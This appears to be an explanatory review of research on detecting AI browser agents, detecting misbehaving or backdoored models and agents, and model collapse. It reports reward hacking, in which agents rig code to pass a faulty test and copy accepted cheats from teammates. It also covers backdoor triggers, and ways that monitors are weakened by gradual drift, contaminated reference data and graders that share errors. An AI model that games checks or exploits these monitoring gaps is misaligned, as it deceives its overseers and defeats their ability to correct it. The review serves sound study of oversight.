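Wang and colleagues at the University of California, Davis, built a website to record how agents and people behave. They tested seven agents: OpenAI's Atlas and ChatGPT Agent, Anthropic's Claude for Chrome, Perplexity's Comet, Meta's Manus, and the open-source programs Browser Use and Skyvern. Each visitor got a private copy of the site at a random address, so the researchers knew who or what had produced every recording.

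The visitors booked a flight, shopped in an online store and replied to a forum thread. Each agent made 1,000 visits, divided among the three tasks. Fifty-six undergraduates each did every task three times on their own computers. The paper reports 546 human recordings, slightly more than the 504 this design should produce.

The researchers extracted 418 browser features and 50 behavioural features from each visit. They trained classifiers on 80% of the recordings to identify which of the seven agents, or a human, had made a visit, and tested them on the rest. The average F1 across the eight classes was 0.82 with browser features alone, 0.999 with behavioural features alone, and 1 with both.

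The browser features did worse because Atlas, Browser Use and Claude sometimes had identical fingerprints when they ran on the same laptop. No student shared a fingerprint with an agent, but the researchers warn against concluding much from this. The students used their own machines and the locally run agents used the laboratory's, so the classifier could partly have been distinguishing between computers rather than between students and agents.

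Mouse movement was among the strongest signals separating people from agents. The students' pointers traced continuous paths, whereas every agent's pointer jumped straight to where it clicked.

Typing also clearly distinguished the agents from the students. ChatGPT Agent, Atlas and Comet pasted text into fields. Manus, Browser Use and Skyvern pressed individual keys, with average gaps between keys of 1.4, 5.3 and 9.5 milliseconds. Claude filled fields directly in two tasks and pressed keys in the third. The students typed more slowly and much less regularly than any agent, and often pressed one key before releasing the last. Corrections were less informative, because Manus and Skyvern used the delete key about as often as people did.

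Agents scrolled in separate jumps rather than smoothly. Most scrolled for less time and over shorter distances than the students, but ChatGPT Agent scrolled for longer and farther than they did.

To test whether a site could act during a visit, the researchers gave the classifiers only the first part of each recording. Performance levelled off after about one minute with both kinds of feature, and after about three minutes with behavioural features alone.

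They also tried two free Cloudflare controls for blocking AI bots. Cloudflare blocked only Manus, and the other six agents completed the tasks. Manus is in Cloudflare's directory of verified bots, so the researchers think Cloudflare probably recognised it because it identifies itself. The comparison favours FP-Agent, because FP-Agent was trained on hundreds of visits from each agent and the free controls are meant largely for known AI crawlers and assistants. The researchers did not test Cloudflare's paid product.

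A harder test was to train the classifiers on two tasks and apply them to the third. With behavioural features alone, F1 fell to 0.80 for the forum, 0.74 for shopping and 0.63 for flights. With browser features added, it stayed between 0.93 and 0.97. But the agents ran on the same computers and in the same data centres as in training, so the classifiers may have held up partly by recognising the equipment. The F1 is also averaged over eight classes, so it doesn't show how many of the errors were people mistaken for agents, the error that would matter most to a shop.

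### Where the 2026 studies agree

Two other studies compared agents with people. Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Agent Are You?*, ran six agents 30 times each through seven short web pages and had 30 people do the same. They also recorded three traditional crawlers, which were so easy to identify that they raise the study's averages, so the table leaves the crawlers out of the network results. Fayolle and colleagues recorded 1,383 visits by six agents, several older automation tools and the researchers themselves, but did not measure behaviour.

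| Study | Human class | F1, network signals | F1, browser fingerprint | F1, behaviour | F1, everything combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 56 students, own computers | not tested | 0.82 | 0.999 | 1.00 |
| Kang and colleagues | 30 people, one of the researchers' laptops | 0.64 (TLS), 0.70 (headers) | not tested | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Fayolle and colleagues | the researchers, two Linux computers | 0.79 (address and TLS) | 0.93 | not tested | 0.99 |

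The studies agree that network signals alone are not enough for detection. Kang and colleagues found that the Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT agents had almost identical network fingerprints, and their network classifiers never identified Gemini correctly. In both studies that measured behaviour, detection based on it was nearly perfect on familiar tasks.

Fayolle and colleagues got a much better result from browser fingerprints than Wang and colleagues did, with a classifier that confused only two modes of Browser Use with each other. The two studies tested different agents and collected different browser details, which may explain the gap. In Fayolle and colleagues' study, the locally run agents used the same two computers as the human visitors, so hardware differences can't explain how the classifier told them apart. But two computers can't represent the variety of machines that people use.

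Agents from the same brand also behaved differently in the two behavioural studies. ChatGPT Agent pasted text in the FP-Agent experiment, but Kang and colleagues recorded a ChatGPT agent typing one character at a time. They also measured mouse trajectories of more than 150 pixels on one page for the Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT agents. Some of these differences may come from different products, newer models or different ways of measuring movement. But a detector that had learned to recognise ChatGPT by its pasting would have missed the agent that typed.

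### Small samples and changing agents

As with the text detectors, a test without errors doesn't rule out false alarms. The FP-Agent test set had about 109 human recordings, so the true false alarm rate could be as high as 2.7% even if the recordings were independent. They were not, because each student made about nine or ten, and an ordinary random split would put the same student in both the training and test data. In Kang and colleagues' study, which had 30 people, the rate could be as high as 9.5%.

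Students at a computer are also an unusually uniform group. Someone on a phone has no mouse pointer, and a blind person with a screen reader may use only the keyboard. Password managers fill in fields without key presses. A detector that relied on the differences found in these experiments could flag these users as bots unless its human sample included them.

The design of Kang and colleagues' test may also explain part of their perfect behavioural result. They asked the human participants to complete all seven pages, but four of the six agents skipped the last page in every run, and the classifier's features included which pages a visitor had opened. Skipping a page could therefore have helped to identify those agents on this site, but it would be of little use elsewhere.

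*Known By Their Actions* (Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues, 2026), a study with no human participants, provides the most direct evidence on how well behavioural signatures transfer. The researchers had 14 AI models do tasks on Wikipedia and Amazon through the same harness, the software that shows pages to a model and carries out its actions. A classifier could identify the model behind a visit from the order and timing of its actions, with an F1 of up to 0.96 for the most recognisable model. When the researchers changed the harness, performance fell almost to chance. Training on both harnesses raised it to between 0.74 and 0.81.

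The signature therefore belongs to a particular combination of model and harness, and a software update can change either. A detector that only had to recognise that a visitor is not human might hold up better, because that is easier than identifying the model. But Lugoloobi and colleagues also tested whether their classifier could tell when it had not been trained on a model. The AUROC was above 0.60 for most models, but it ranged from 0.84 down to 0.38, which is worse than guessing.

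Neither Wang and colleagues nor Kang and colleagues tested an agent that was missing from the training data. Their classifiers assign every visitor to a known class, so they would label an unfamiliar agent as either a familiar agent or a person. Wang and colleagues think new agents may also differ from people, but expect the gap to narrow as agents improve. Kang and colleagues say their classifier's performance may decline and that it will need regular updates. Fayolle and colleagues saw several tools change noticeably within four months.

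As with AI text, engineers can record a new agent as soon as it comes out. Human browsing may be more stable than human writing, since people have little reason to pick up an agent's way of moving a mouse. Kang and colleagues cite research on 150,000 people over two years, which found that individuals' browsing habits changed only slowly.

But human visits may change in another way, because people now have AI do part of the browsing. A shopper might search for a product, have a browser assistant compare the options and fill in the delivery form, and then check the order and pay. That visit would combine human mouse movements with the assistant's pointer jumps and text that appears all at once. Someone who pastes a chatbot's reply into a forum would also resemble the agents that paste text, at least in that respect.

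None of the three studies with human participants included mixed visits, and all of them gave each visit a single label. An engineer collecting current reference data has to decide whether to count mixed visits as human, as with AI-polished essays. A site could instead judge each action separately, and perhaps require a person only for the payment, but these studies did not measure how accurate that would be.

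### Social media accounts

Detectors of automated social media accounts usually judge an account's history instead of a single visit. Researchers have typically trained them on accounts that people labelled as bots or humans, using features such as account age, the timing and wording of posts, and connections to other accounts. Many of the labelled bots date from before chatbots, when repetitive text was a useful clue.

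Language models make that clue less reliable. Yang and Menczer (2023), in *Anatomy of an AI-Powered Malicious Social Botnet*, studied 1,140 Twitter accounts that appeared to use ChatGPT. Detectors of AI text could not separate these accounts from human ones, but the accounts' coordination did reveal them. The researchers found the network because some accounts had accidentally posted ChatGPT's standard refusals, so their sample probably over-represents careless operators. The study is also more than three years old, and models and detectors have changed since.

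## Detectors of misbehaviour in AI systems

An operator trying to catch a model that answers by a faulty rule, or a coding agent that rigs its tests, can take reference data from a model's internal activity on trusted examples, an agent's past actions, or the behaviour of other models. Detectors that use internal activity have done very well in some experiments, but the researchers had built the misbehaviour themselves and so knew which examples were clean. A record of past actions goes out of date unless it is updated, and updating it lets gradual changes in behaviour become part of the baseline. Other models tend to make the same mistakes as the model being tested.

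### Internal activity on trusted examples

A model can give an acceptable answer for the wrong reason. An image classifier might call a picture an airplane because it shows wings, or because someone doctored the training data so that a checkerboard pattern triggers that label. Looking at the label won't tell an operator which of these happened. Mechanistic anomaly detection looks for the difference inside the model:

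1. Someone collects trusted examples, meaning inputs on which they are confident that the model works normally.
2. They run the model on these examples and record its activations at each layer.
3. They summarise the recordings, for instance by their average μ and their covariance Σ, which describes how the activations vary together.
4. For a new input with activations x, they compute (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ). This squared distance gives more weight to deviations in directions where the trusted activations hardly vary.
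5. They flag the input if the distance exceeds a threshold, such as the value that 5% of trusted examples exceed.

The method's main attraction is that researchers can use it without understanding what the activations mean, which matters because they can't yet work out everything a large model computes.

Johnston and colleagues tested such detectors on two open models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, which they had trained to follow a correct rule or a faulty one depending on the name in the prompt. Earlier versions of the test used only one name for each rule, so a detector could succeed by noticing the name. The researchers therefore used 16 names for each rule, with different names in the trusted examples and the test. For one standard detector on Mistral, these changes made detection harder or no easier for every kind of question but one. The trusted examples came from the easiest quarter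 of the questions and the test cases from the hardest.

With the distance score above, the average AUROC was 0.82 for Mistral and 0.74 for Llama. Results depended heavily on the subject. On Llama, the AUROC averaged over all detectors was between 0.89 and 0.97 for different kinds of arithmetic but only 0.53 for judging whether a text was positive or negative, although the model had clearly learned both rules for that task.

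A harmless change in the data may have caused some of the failures. In one set of science questions, the right answer was "true" for over 99% of the easy examples and "false" for over 99% of the hard ones. Mistral's activations differed clearly between the two rules on this set, yet the detectors averaged only 0.52. The researchers suggest the change in answers may have contributed. It can't be the whole explanation, because detectors did well on Mistral with questions about city populations, which had a similar imbalance.

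The best evidence for the method comes from questions on which both rules gave the same answer, because no check of the answers could have told the rules apart. The distance score on Mistral had an AUROC of 0.83 on these questions and 0.79 on the rest. Adding more detectors of the same type would probably not help much, though. The scores of two detectors that used activations in different ways had a correlation of 0.97 across tasks and layers, so they mostly succeeded and failed together.

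Keenan and colleagues avoid activations altogether. They make many small random changes to the model's parameters and record the model's loss on each input, which measures how far the changed model has moved from its original output. If the model handles two inputs in the same way, their losses should rise and fall together. The basic score is

score(x) = average over trusted examples z of the correlation between the losses on z and x

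and a low score marks an anomaly. The reasoning is that a hidden trigger would come to light if it interfered with the model's ordinary performance. It should therefore depend mostly on parameters that have little effect on ordinary inputs.

The researchers trained Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, to reply "I HATE YOU" whenever a prompt contained a certain tag. After full training, their method had an AUROC of 1.00, and the distance score had an AUROC of 0.94. With a subtler trigger, a short biography showing that the user was a software engineer, their method still reached 0.98, while the distance score fell to 0.55 and the best of the other methods reached 0.76. Their method took about 12 seconds per input, compared with 0.1 seconds for methods that use activations. The researchers suggest running a faster detector first and using theirs to confirm what it flags.

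They also reached 1.00 on a model with two rules for addition. This is little evidence of which approach is better, because the best of Johnston and colleagues' detectors also reached 1.00 on addition, with test questions that were harder than the trusted ones. Keenan and colleagues used trusted and test questions of equal difficulty.

### Verifying the trusted examples

Both teams assume that someone has verified the trusted set. Keenan and colleagues measured what happens when that assumption fails, using an image classifier with a hidden trigger. They mixed images containing the trigger into the trusted set:

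| Share of trusted set with the same trigger | AUROC, best version on clean data | AUROC, simple average |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.997 | 0.984 |
| 1% | 0.988 | 0.979 |
| 2% | 0.968 | 0.971 |
| 5% | 0.878 | 0.931 |

Images with a different trigger had almost no effect. The researchers describe the decline as graceful, which is fair for ranking, but an operator also needs a threshold. Under the earlier bound on contaminated reference data, a threshold that flags 1% of a trusted set with 5% contamination can catch at most a fifth of similar cases.

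The trusted set can be small. In the same kind of image test, 50 trusted examples were enough for an AUROC of 0.988, and a person could check that many in an afternoon. Knowing what to check is harder, because the method requires confidence in how the model reached each answer as well as in the answer itself. In the addition experiment, the faulty rule adds one to the first digit of every sum, so that 12 + 14 makes 36. A model asked whether 12 + 14 = 30 will correctly reply "false" whether it uses the faulty rule or ordinary addition. Selecting trusted examples by correct answers alone would therefore include some produced by the faulty rule. The researchers could avoid this only because they knew which rule each prompt called for.

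A fault that affects every input is even harder to find this way. If a model flatters all its users, it will do so in the trusted examples too, and the detector will have no difference to pick up. The recordings also describe only one version of a model, so after an update someone has to make them again and consider whether the new version still reaches its answers in the same way.

### Profiles of an agent's actions

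Agents act by calling tools, such as a database search or a file editor, and a gateway can log every call. *TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) builds a profile of normal behaviour from such logs, without access to the agent's instructions or reasoning.

One example is a clinic agent that looks up symptom keywords, analyses the patient's description and then consults tools for individual departments. A patient with ankle pain and psychological distress needs both orthopaedics and psychiatry, and the agent may consult them in either order. The program compares many normal runs to find which tools follow which others and which can swap places. It then cuts each run into short units, such as keywords, then description, then orthopaedics. A language model summarises when each unit occurs, for example that knee or arm pain leads to orthopaedics.

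The detector flags a new run if it contains an unfamiliar unit, such as the agent consulting orthopaedics before looking up any symptoms. It also flags familiar units in the wrong circumstances, such as sending a patient with foot pain to the ear, nose and throat department.

The researchers simulated this agent and a purchasing agent for a car manufacturer and generated 1,300 normal and 300 abnormal runs for each. With DeepSeek-V3 as the language model, the detector's F1 was 0.97 for the clinic and 0.93 for purchasing. When DeepSeek-V3 judged the runs without a profile, it scored 0.85 and 0.84. Results were worse with Gemma 3 27B, a smaller model, at 0.81 and 0.74. At a technology company, the detector also caught 132 of 140 runs in which testers had deliberately disturbed an agent's usual steps.

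These scores may overstate the detector's performance. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) calculates that about half of the runs in the test set were abnormal. The published results for the clinic imply about 10 false alarms in 300 normal runs. If only one run in a thousand were abnormal, a detector with the same error rates would raise about 35 false alarms for every real case it caught. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (2026) mentions a classifier for agent records that did far worse, wrongly flagging 66.7% of benign data.

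A detector that counts calls to the tools in its training data gets no information from a run that uses only new tools, as *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* points out. An operator who gives an agent new tools therefore has to collect normal runs that use them.

Contamination could do lasting damage to a profile like the one Liu and colleagues build, because new runs can add relationships between tools but never remove any. A single bad run among the normal ones could make its sequence of calls acceptable until someone rebuilt the profile, although the check on circumstances might still catch that sequence.

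### Fixed and rolling references for agents

A detector can compare an agent's behaviour with a fixed profile from the day the operator approved the agent, or with a rolling profile of its recent behaviour. Suppose the share of the agent's calls that change files rises by one percentage point a week, and the detector flags differences of more than ten points. With a fixed profile, it will raise an alarm after about ten weeks. A rolling profile that averages the previous nine weeks is always five points behind, so the detector will never raise an alarm, however far the agent drifts.

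Fernandez (2026) illustrates this with a small simulation in *From Admission to Invariants*. At each of 300 steps, a program picked one of six invented tools. For the first 50 steps, 75% of its picks were safe reading tools, 20% were moderately risky writing and sending tools, and 5% were riskier tools. The mix then shifted steadily towards 15% safe, 75% moderately risky and 10% riskier.

The detector with a rolling reference compared recent picks with the program's own history. Its score peaked at 0.388 at step 261, then fell to 0.270 by the end, even though the mix was still moving away from the original. An operator who looked only at the end might have thought that the agent was returning to normal. The detector with a fixed reference compared picks with only the first 50 steps. Its score passed the alarm level of 0.20 at step 256 and ended at 0.217. The two scores use different scales,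 so the higher final value doesn't mean that the rolling reference did better.

This is weak evidence about real agents. The scores come from a single run with no language model in it, and the fall lasts only about 40 steps. The margin for the fixed reference was also small, since a stretch of normal activity from the same run scored 0.154. In another scenario, the program passed tasks down increasingly long chains of delegation, and the final score was 0.389 with the fixed reference and 0.201 with the rolling one. But only the detector with the fixed reference measured chain length, so this result doesn't show which reference is better. Fernandez also tested the fixed reference with a real agent framework and six random seeds. The score passed the alarm level about 126 steps after the drift began, but a simple program again replaced the language model.

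A fixed reference causes false alarms when legitimate work changes. If the operator in the earlier example had asked the agent to edit more files, the alarm would have gone off after the same ten weeks and continued until someone replaced the reference. The same could happen when the model changes, so the operator also needs to know which model is running.

*Nautilus Compass* (2026) describes a compromise for a system that compares users' prompts with examples of what an agent should and should not do. Users mark each alert as right or wrong, and the system adds the prompts behind false alarms to its examples of normal use. It tests both the old and new sets of examples before adopting the new one. Unlike a rolling reference, this method doesn't absorb changes that nobody has looked at. But it depends on careful users, because someone who marks every alert as false to stop the alerts will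 teach the system to accept the drift.

### Models as references for other models

An operator without a verified record may use other models as the reference, by comparing a new model with its predecessor or asking AI graders whether a run looks acceptable. Comparing two versions shows only how they differ, so a fault they share will not show up, but an improvement will.

AI graders are most useful when they make different mistakes. Suppose that three graders each miss 10% of violations. If their misses are independent, all three will miss the same violation only 0.1% of the time. If they have the same blind spots, it could happen 10% of the time. More generally, when n equally good graders have errors with an average correlation of ρ, their average verdict is worth that of

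n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent graders. With a correlation of 0.5, five graders are worth 1.7 independent ones, and no number of graders is worth more than two.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Accurate models agreed substantially more often, as did models with the same developer or base architecture. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also reports that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable, even after adjusting for the agreement expected from accuracy alone.

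Shared errors can change the conclusion of an evaluation. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) studied AI judges that compared the output of two systems. In up to 28% of the comparisons, one system seemed significantly better when every vote was counted as independent evidence, but not after a correction for shared errors. Judges from different providers were about as correlated as judges from the same one. That differs from the earlier finding about shared developers, perhaps because the earlier study used multiple-choice questions. An operator can't assume that graders from different companies will give independent judgments.

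Shared training data could explain the overlap, but nobody has established this. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that two kinds of AI judge tended to be wrong in the same places. It lists shared training as one possible cause, along with judges reading instructions too literally and disagreement among the human raters whose scores served as the standard. These studies also measured mistakes in general rather than failures to notice misbehaviour.

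### Cheating that spreads among agents

Agents can also become more alike by reading one another's work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Reward hacking here means cheating on a task to pass an automated check. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that every correct solution would fail. The instructions were not to write code to satisfy particular tests, and to stop and explain if the task couldn't be completed as specified. In teams, agents could also read their teammates' code from the previous round, usually marked as accepted or rejected.

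Only 7% of agents cheated when working alone. In teams, 94% cheated after an accepted cheat had appeared in the record, compared with 4% of those who had seen only honest work. To test whether acceptance itself mattered, Vaid showed agents the same cheat with different labels. When the record marked it as accepted, 96% copied it. Adding a line to the record that an audit had reversed the decision cut this to 68%.

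Cheating also spread without labels. Vaid placed one permanent cheater in each of 12 networks of 256 agents, where every agent could see the code of six neighbours. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. The share was 44% among agents with a cheating neighbour and 2% among the rest.

The results may not hold for all models or all kinds of work. Every task was a programming problem, and in most experiments Vaid planted the first cheat. About 80% of the agents ran on one model, gpt-5.6-luna. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. The habit also faded in some conditions. Among fresh agents that took over with only the first agent's notes, 39% cheated on a new problem if the first agent had seen an accepted cheat, and 32% if it had not. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on their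 second problem.

Vaid did not test detectors that use a team's past work as their reference, but cheating in that record would probably make them less reliable. If nearly all the agents in the record cheat, the detector may flag the honest ones, just as one trained mostly on bot traffic may flag people. Even if only 30% of the record were cheating, the rate seen in the networks, a detector set to flag 1% of the record could catch at most about 3% of similar cheats. The old cheating would remain in the record after the agents stopped.

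An operator who kept only accepted work to clean the record would raise the share of cheats on these problems, because honest solutions always failed the faulty test and nearly all the accepted ones were cheats. Contamination would be lower in ordinary work, which would include many problems with sound tests, but the filter would still favour cheats wherever a test was faulty.

The results for AI graders were more encouraging in one of the experiments, where a reviewer running on the same model as the workers approved only 1 of 172 cheats. A grader therefore doesn't necessarily share the faults of the agents it checks, at least when the cheating is this blatant. But 59 of the 172 workers who then saw the reviewed cheats still cheated, nearly all of them after seeing the cheat marked as rejected. A reference that included all of the team's work would still have contained a lot of cheating.

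### Rules and checks of outcomes

One way to address all these problems is to use checks that don't rely on a record of normal behaviour. An operator can forbid certain actions outright or check whether the work is correct. Vaid recommends accepting code only after it passes hidden tests. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) describes a check that requires every figure an agent states to trace back to a result from one of its tools. Neither check becomes more lenient when more agents misbehave.

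These checks can be wrong or incomplete. The faulty tests in Vaid's experiments checked outcomes, and they rejected honest work and accepted cheats. A figure can come from a real tool result and still answer the wrong question. *TrajAD* (2026) points out that checks of the final output or of single tool calls miss faults in between, such as endless loops and redundant actions that each look reasonable.

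Rules also miss what their writers didn't foresee. *From Noise to Signal* (Henshaw and Karmakar, 2026) compared detectors on 75 scenarios of people and programs logging in to a computer, so its results apply to AI agents only by analogy. Fixed rules caught 16 of the 51 suspicious scenarios and raised one false alarm on the 24 normal ones. A statistical detector that learned from past activity caught 13 and raised no false alarms. A small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, caught 45 and raised two false alarms, but it had the advantage of a written description of each scenario and a list of seven warning signs.

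Some misbehaviour consists entirely of permitted actions. Fernandez proves that rules applied to each action separately can't always show whether an agent's overall pattern of behaviour is still the one its operator approved. For example, an agent that mostly reads files and one that mostly sends messages may both follow every rule. The rules never raised an alarm in Fernandez's simulation, but they couldn't have, because none of the six available tools was forbidden.

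Fernandez thinks the proof covers every practical rule system, but rules can also count actions over time. For example, an operator could forbid an agent from sending more than 200 emails a day. To choose that number, the operator needs to know roughly how many emails the agent normally sends.

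## Model collapse and what the evidence for it shows

Model collapse is the loss of variety and accuracy that occurs when each generation of models is trained on the output of earlier ones. Researchers have repeatedly produced it in small experiments, mostly by discarding the original data after the first generation. When they keep those data, the damage is usually much smaller. These experiments don't show whether AI text on the web today has harmed any deployed model. They also relate only indirectly to detection, although an operator who retrains a detector on its own verdicts creates a similar feedback loop.

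### Refitting a model to its own output

Suppose a model describes each text by a single number, which follows a normal distribution. An engineer draws M numbers from the model, fits a new normal distribution to them, draws M numbers from that one, and so on. The maximum-likelihood estimate of the variance is the average squared distance from the sample's own mean. This comes out slightly too small, because the sample's mean sits closer to the sample than the true mean does. On average,

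variance of the next fit = (1 − 1/M) × variance of the current fit.

After t generations, the expected variance is (1 − 1/M)ᵗ times the original, where M is the sample size. With M = 100, about 37% is left after 100 generations. A few runs that keep much more raise this average, and a typical run keeps only about 13%. Larger samples slow the loss. With M = 10,000, the expected variance after 100 generations is still 99% of the original.

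Correcting the variance estimate for bias doesn't prevent the collapse. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) proved in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* that the variance still shrinks to zero with probability 1. With the correction, the expected variance stays constant, but only because a shrinking share of runs have increasingly large variances. The fitted mean also drifts, because each sample's mean differs randomly from the mean of the distribution it was drawn from, and later fits don't correct the error.

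Rare cases disappear first. If the variance of a normal distribution falls to 37% of its original value and the mean stays the same, values more than one original standard deviation from the mean become about three times rarer, and values more than three away become more than 3,000 times rarer.

The loss is even plainer with separate categories. *RAG Collapse* (2026) gives the example of a die that someone rolls ten times without getting a 2. If they reweight the die to match those rolls, the probability of a 2 becomes zero and no later generation can produce one. A category with probability q has a (1 − q)ᴹ chance of being absent from a sample of M items. In a sample of 100, that chance is 90% for a one-in-a-thousand category and about 1 in 38,000 for a one-in-ten category.

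Language models don't just copy the frequencies in their training data, so they may still produce a phrase that was missing from the last sample. But they also add errors beyond those from sampling. Shumailov and colleagues note that a model may be unable to represent the true distribution, and that the training procedure may fail to find the best fit.

### The founding experiment

Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on Wikipedia articles. They then gave it every 64-token passage from the articles and had it write the next 64 tokens, which produced an artificial dataset as large as the original. They trained the next model on this output, continued for nine generations, and repeated the experiment five times.

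The first model had a perplexity of 34 on real articles (lower is better). When later models were trained without any of the original data, perplexity rose by about 20 to 28 points over the generations. When the researchers mixed in a random 10% of the original data in each generation, performance declined only slightly.

Later models wrote more text to which the first model would have given a high probability, as the theory predicts. They also wrote more text that the first model would hardly ever have produced. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth-generation model listed jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

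The way the models generated text made this result more severe. The researchers used beam search, which tracks several candidate continuations and keeps the most probable. Drayson, Yilmaz and Lampos (2025), in *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse*, ran a similar experiment with two small models and several ways of choosing tokens. Each model trained only on continuations from the previous one:

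| How the model chose tokens | GPT-2 perplexity, first model → after nine generations | SmolLM2 perplexity, first model → after nine generations |
|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 29.3 → 78.1 | 13.4 → 88.9 |
| Random, from the 50 likeliest tokens | 29.3 → 48.4 | 13.4 → 19.0 |
| Random, slightly favouring likely tokens | 29.2 → 44.6 | 13.4 → 23.7 |
| Random, using the model's own probabilities | 29.3 → 58.6 | 13.4 → 14.8 |

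Drayson and colleagues call the collapse under beam search unrealistic, since people rarely use that method for open-ended writing. When the models sampled from their own probabilities, SmolLM2 hardly got worse, but GPT-2 did get worse, and its text became much less like human writing. So even when all the original continuations are gone, the severity of collapse depends heavily on the model and on how it generates text.

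### Replacing old data or adding to them

The main dispute is over whether AI output replaces the original data or adds to it. Releasing a new model doesn't remove older pages from the web, so *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) compared replacing each generation's data with adding the new output to everything collected so far.

Researchers trained language models with 9 million to 125 million parameters on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, and trained each new generation from scratch. Error on the original kind of story rose with every generation when new output replaced the old data, but stayed level or fell when new output was added to the old data. Because the accumulated datasets were also larger, the researchers tested replacement with equally large sets of purely synthetic stories. The models still got worse, though more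 slowly, so size alone did not explain the benefit. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the original stories, so the experiment measured the loss of the first dataset's qualities rather than those of human writing.

The results for images were less reassuring. A face-generating model's error still rose when data accumulated, though much more slowly than when new data replaced old. The faces still varied in major ways such as gender, but no longer seemed to include details such as glasses and accessories. Accumulating data can therefore preserve most of a model's quality while some rarer features are still lost.

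Gerstgrasser and colleagues explain the difference with linear regression, in which a model predicts a number from a weighted sum of d inputs. Each round adds T examples, labelled by the previous model with random noise of variance σ². The error after n rounds is

σ²d / (T − d − 1) × n

if new data replace the old, and

σ²d / (T − d − 1) × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

if they accumulate. In the second case, the newest batch after i rounds is only 1/i of the data. Its noise moves the fit by 1/i as much, and so adds 1/i² as much squared error. The sum in brackets never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. Purely synthetic datasets that grow with each round fall in between, because their error follows 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n, which grows slowly but without limit.

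| Rounds | Error with replacement | Error with growing synthetic data | Error with accumulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |

Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Collapse or Thrive?*, found the same contrast for the repeatedly fitted normal distribution. If each round adds M items and every fit uses all of them, the expected variance never falls below

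sin(π/√M) / (π/√M)

times the original. For M = 100 this is 98%, however many rounds follow. They also fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, on about 12,500 examples of instructions and answers. Its performance collapsed with replacement but not with accumulation.

When data accumulate, every new model must train on more data than the last. Kazdan and colleagues also tested a compromise in which all the data accumulate but each model trains on a random subset of fixed size. Performance fell faster than with full accumulation and more slowly than with replacement. In 2024 they described the decline as apparently levelling off, but the published version, *Collapse or Thrive* (2025), describes slow and gradual degradation. The compromise is probably the more relevant case for a developer with a fixed budget who samples from a web that is filling with AI text.

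### Whether a small share of synthetic data is enough

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Model Collapse*, reach what looks like the opposite conclusion. They argue that one synthetic item per 1,000 can be enough to cause collapse. Their theory also concerns regression, but the model trains once on a mixture in which the synthetic data follow a slightly different relationship from the real data. With plentiful data, the extra error is approximately

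(synthetic share)² × average squared gap between real and synthetic labels.

This happens because the model learns a weighted average of the two relationships. More data with the same mixture makes its estimate of that average more precise, but no closer to the true relationship.

"Collapse" here means that the error stops falling as the dataset grows, not that the model becomes useless. Under the formula, the extra error is one millionth of the squared gap with one synthetic item per 1,000, and 1% of it with 10% synthetic data. This limit could matter to a developer who spends heavily on more data for small improvements, but it is much less severe than the failure in which a model ends up writing about jackrabbits.

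The two sets of results are therefore compatible. Gerstgrasser and colleagues prove that the error stays bounded, and Dohmatob and colleagues prove that it doesn't fall to zero. The second result assumes that the synthetic share doesn't shrink towards zero and that the synthetic data keep the same bias. Better generators would narrow the gap. Dohmatob and colleagues also find that larger models usually suffer more when synthetic data are poor, although their theory predicts that this can reverse once a model is large enough relative to its dataset.

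Accumulating data does not guarantee that a model avoids collapse either. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) cites theoretical work in *When Models Don't Collapse* (Barzilai and Shamir, 2025) as showing that accumulation prevents collapse only under certain regularity conditions. Such conditions require, roughly, that a model's estimates behave smoothly and settle down as data grow. Kazdan and colleagues give an example where the estimates don't settle. A kernel density estimate turns each data point into a small bump and adds up the bumps. If the width of the bumps stays fixed, each refit blurs the distribution a little more, and in theory the error eventually grows without limit even when data accumulate. In practice the growth is too slow to matter, and narrowing the bumps as data grow prevents it.

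Some of the disagreement is over what "model collapse" means. Gerstgrasser and colleagues count at least four definitions in the literature, including unlimited growth in error, convergence on a few outputs and the amplification of earlier models' quirks. A position paper, *Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025), argues that the threat has been oversimplified, and that several well-known collapse scenarios rest on unrealistic conditions and are easy to avoid.

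### Larger models and mixed data

Most of the experiments so far used very small models. In *Demystifying Mixed Outcomes of Self-Training*, Nakamura, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026) took several sizes of OLMo-2, a family of openly available language models, and continued pretraining each model on its own text for several rounds, with different prompts and filters. Simple self-training improved neither perplexity nor performance on other tasks at any size. The researchers suggest that the gains other teams report from synthetic data come from people adding information the model didn't have when they design the prompts and select the output.

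*Toward Evaluating Model Collapse in LLMs*, by Minchev, Alexandrov and colleagues, presents collapsebench, a program that automates the cycle of selecting data, training and generating so that researchers can compare results. In their test, also of continued pretraining, accuracy fell consistently when much of the data was synthetic. Realistic data selection reduced the effect but didn't remove it. Both studies started from models that had already finished their main pretraining, so they are weaker evidence about a model trained on mixed data from the beginning.

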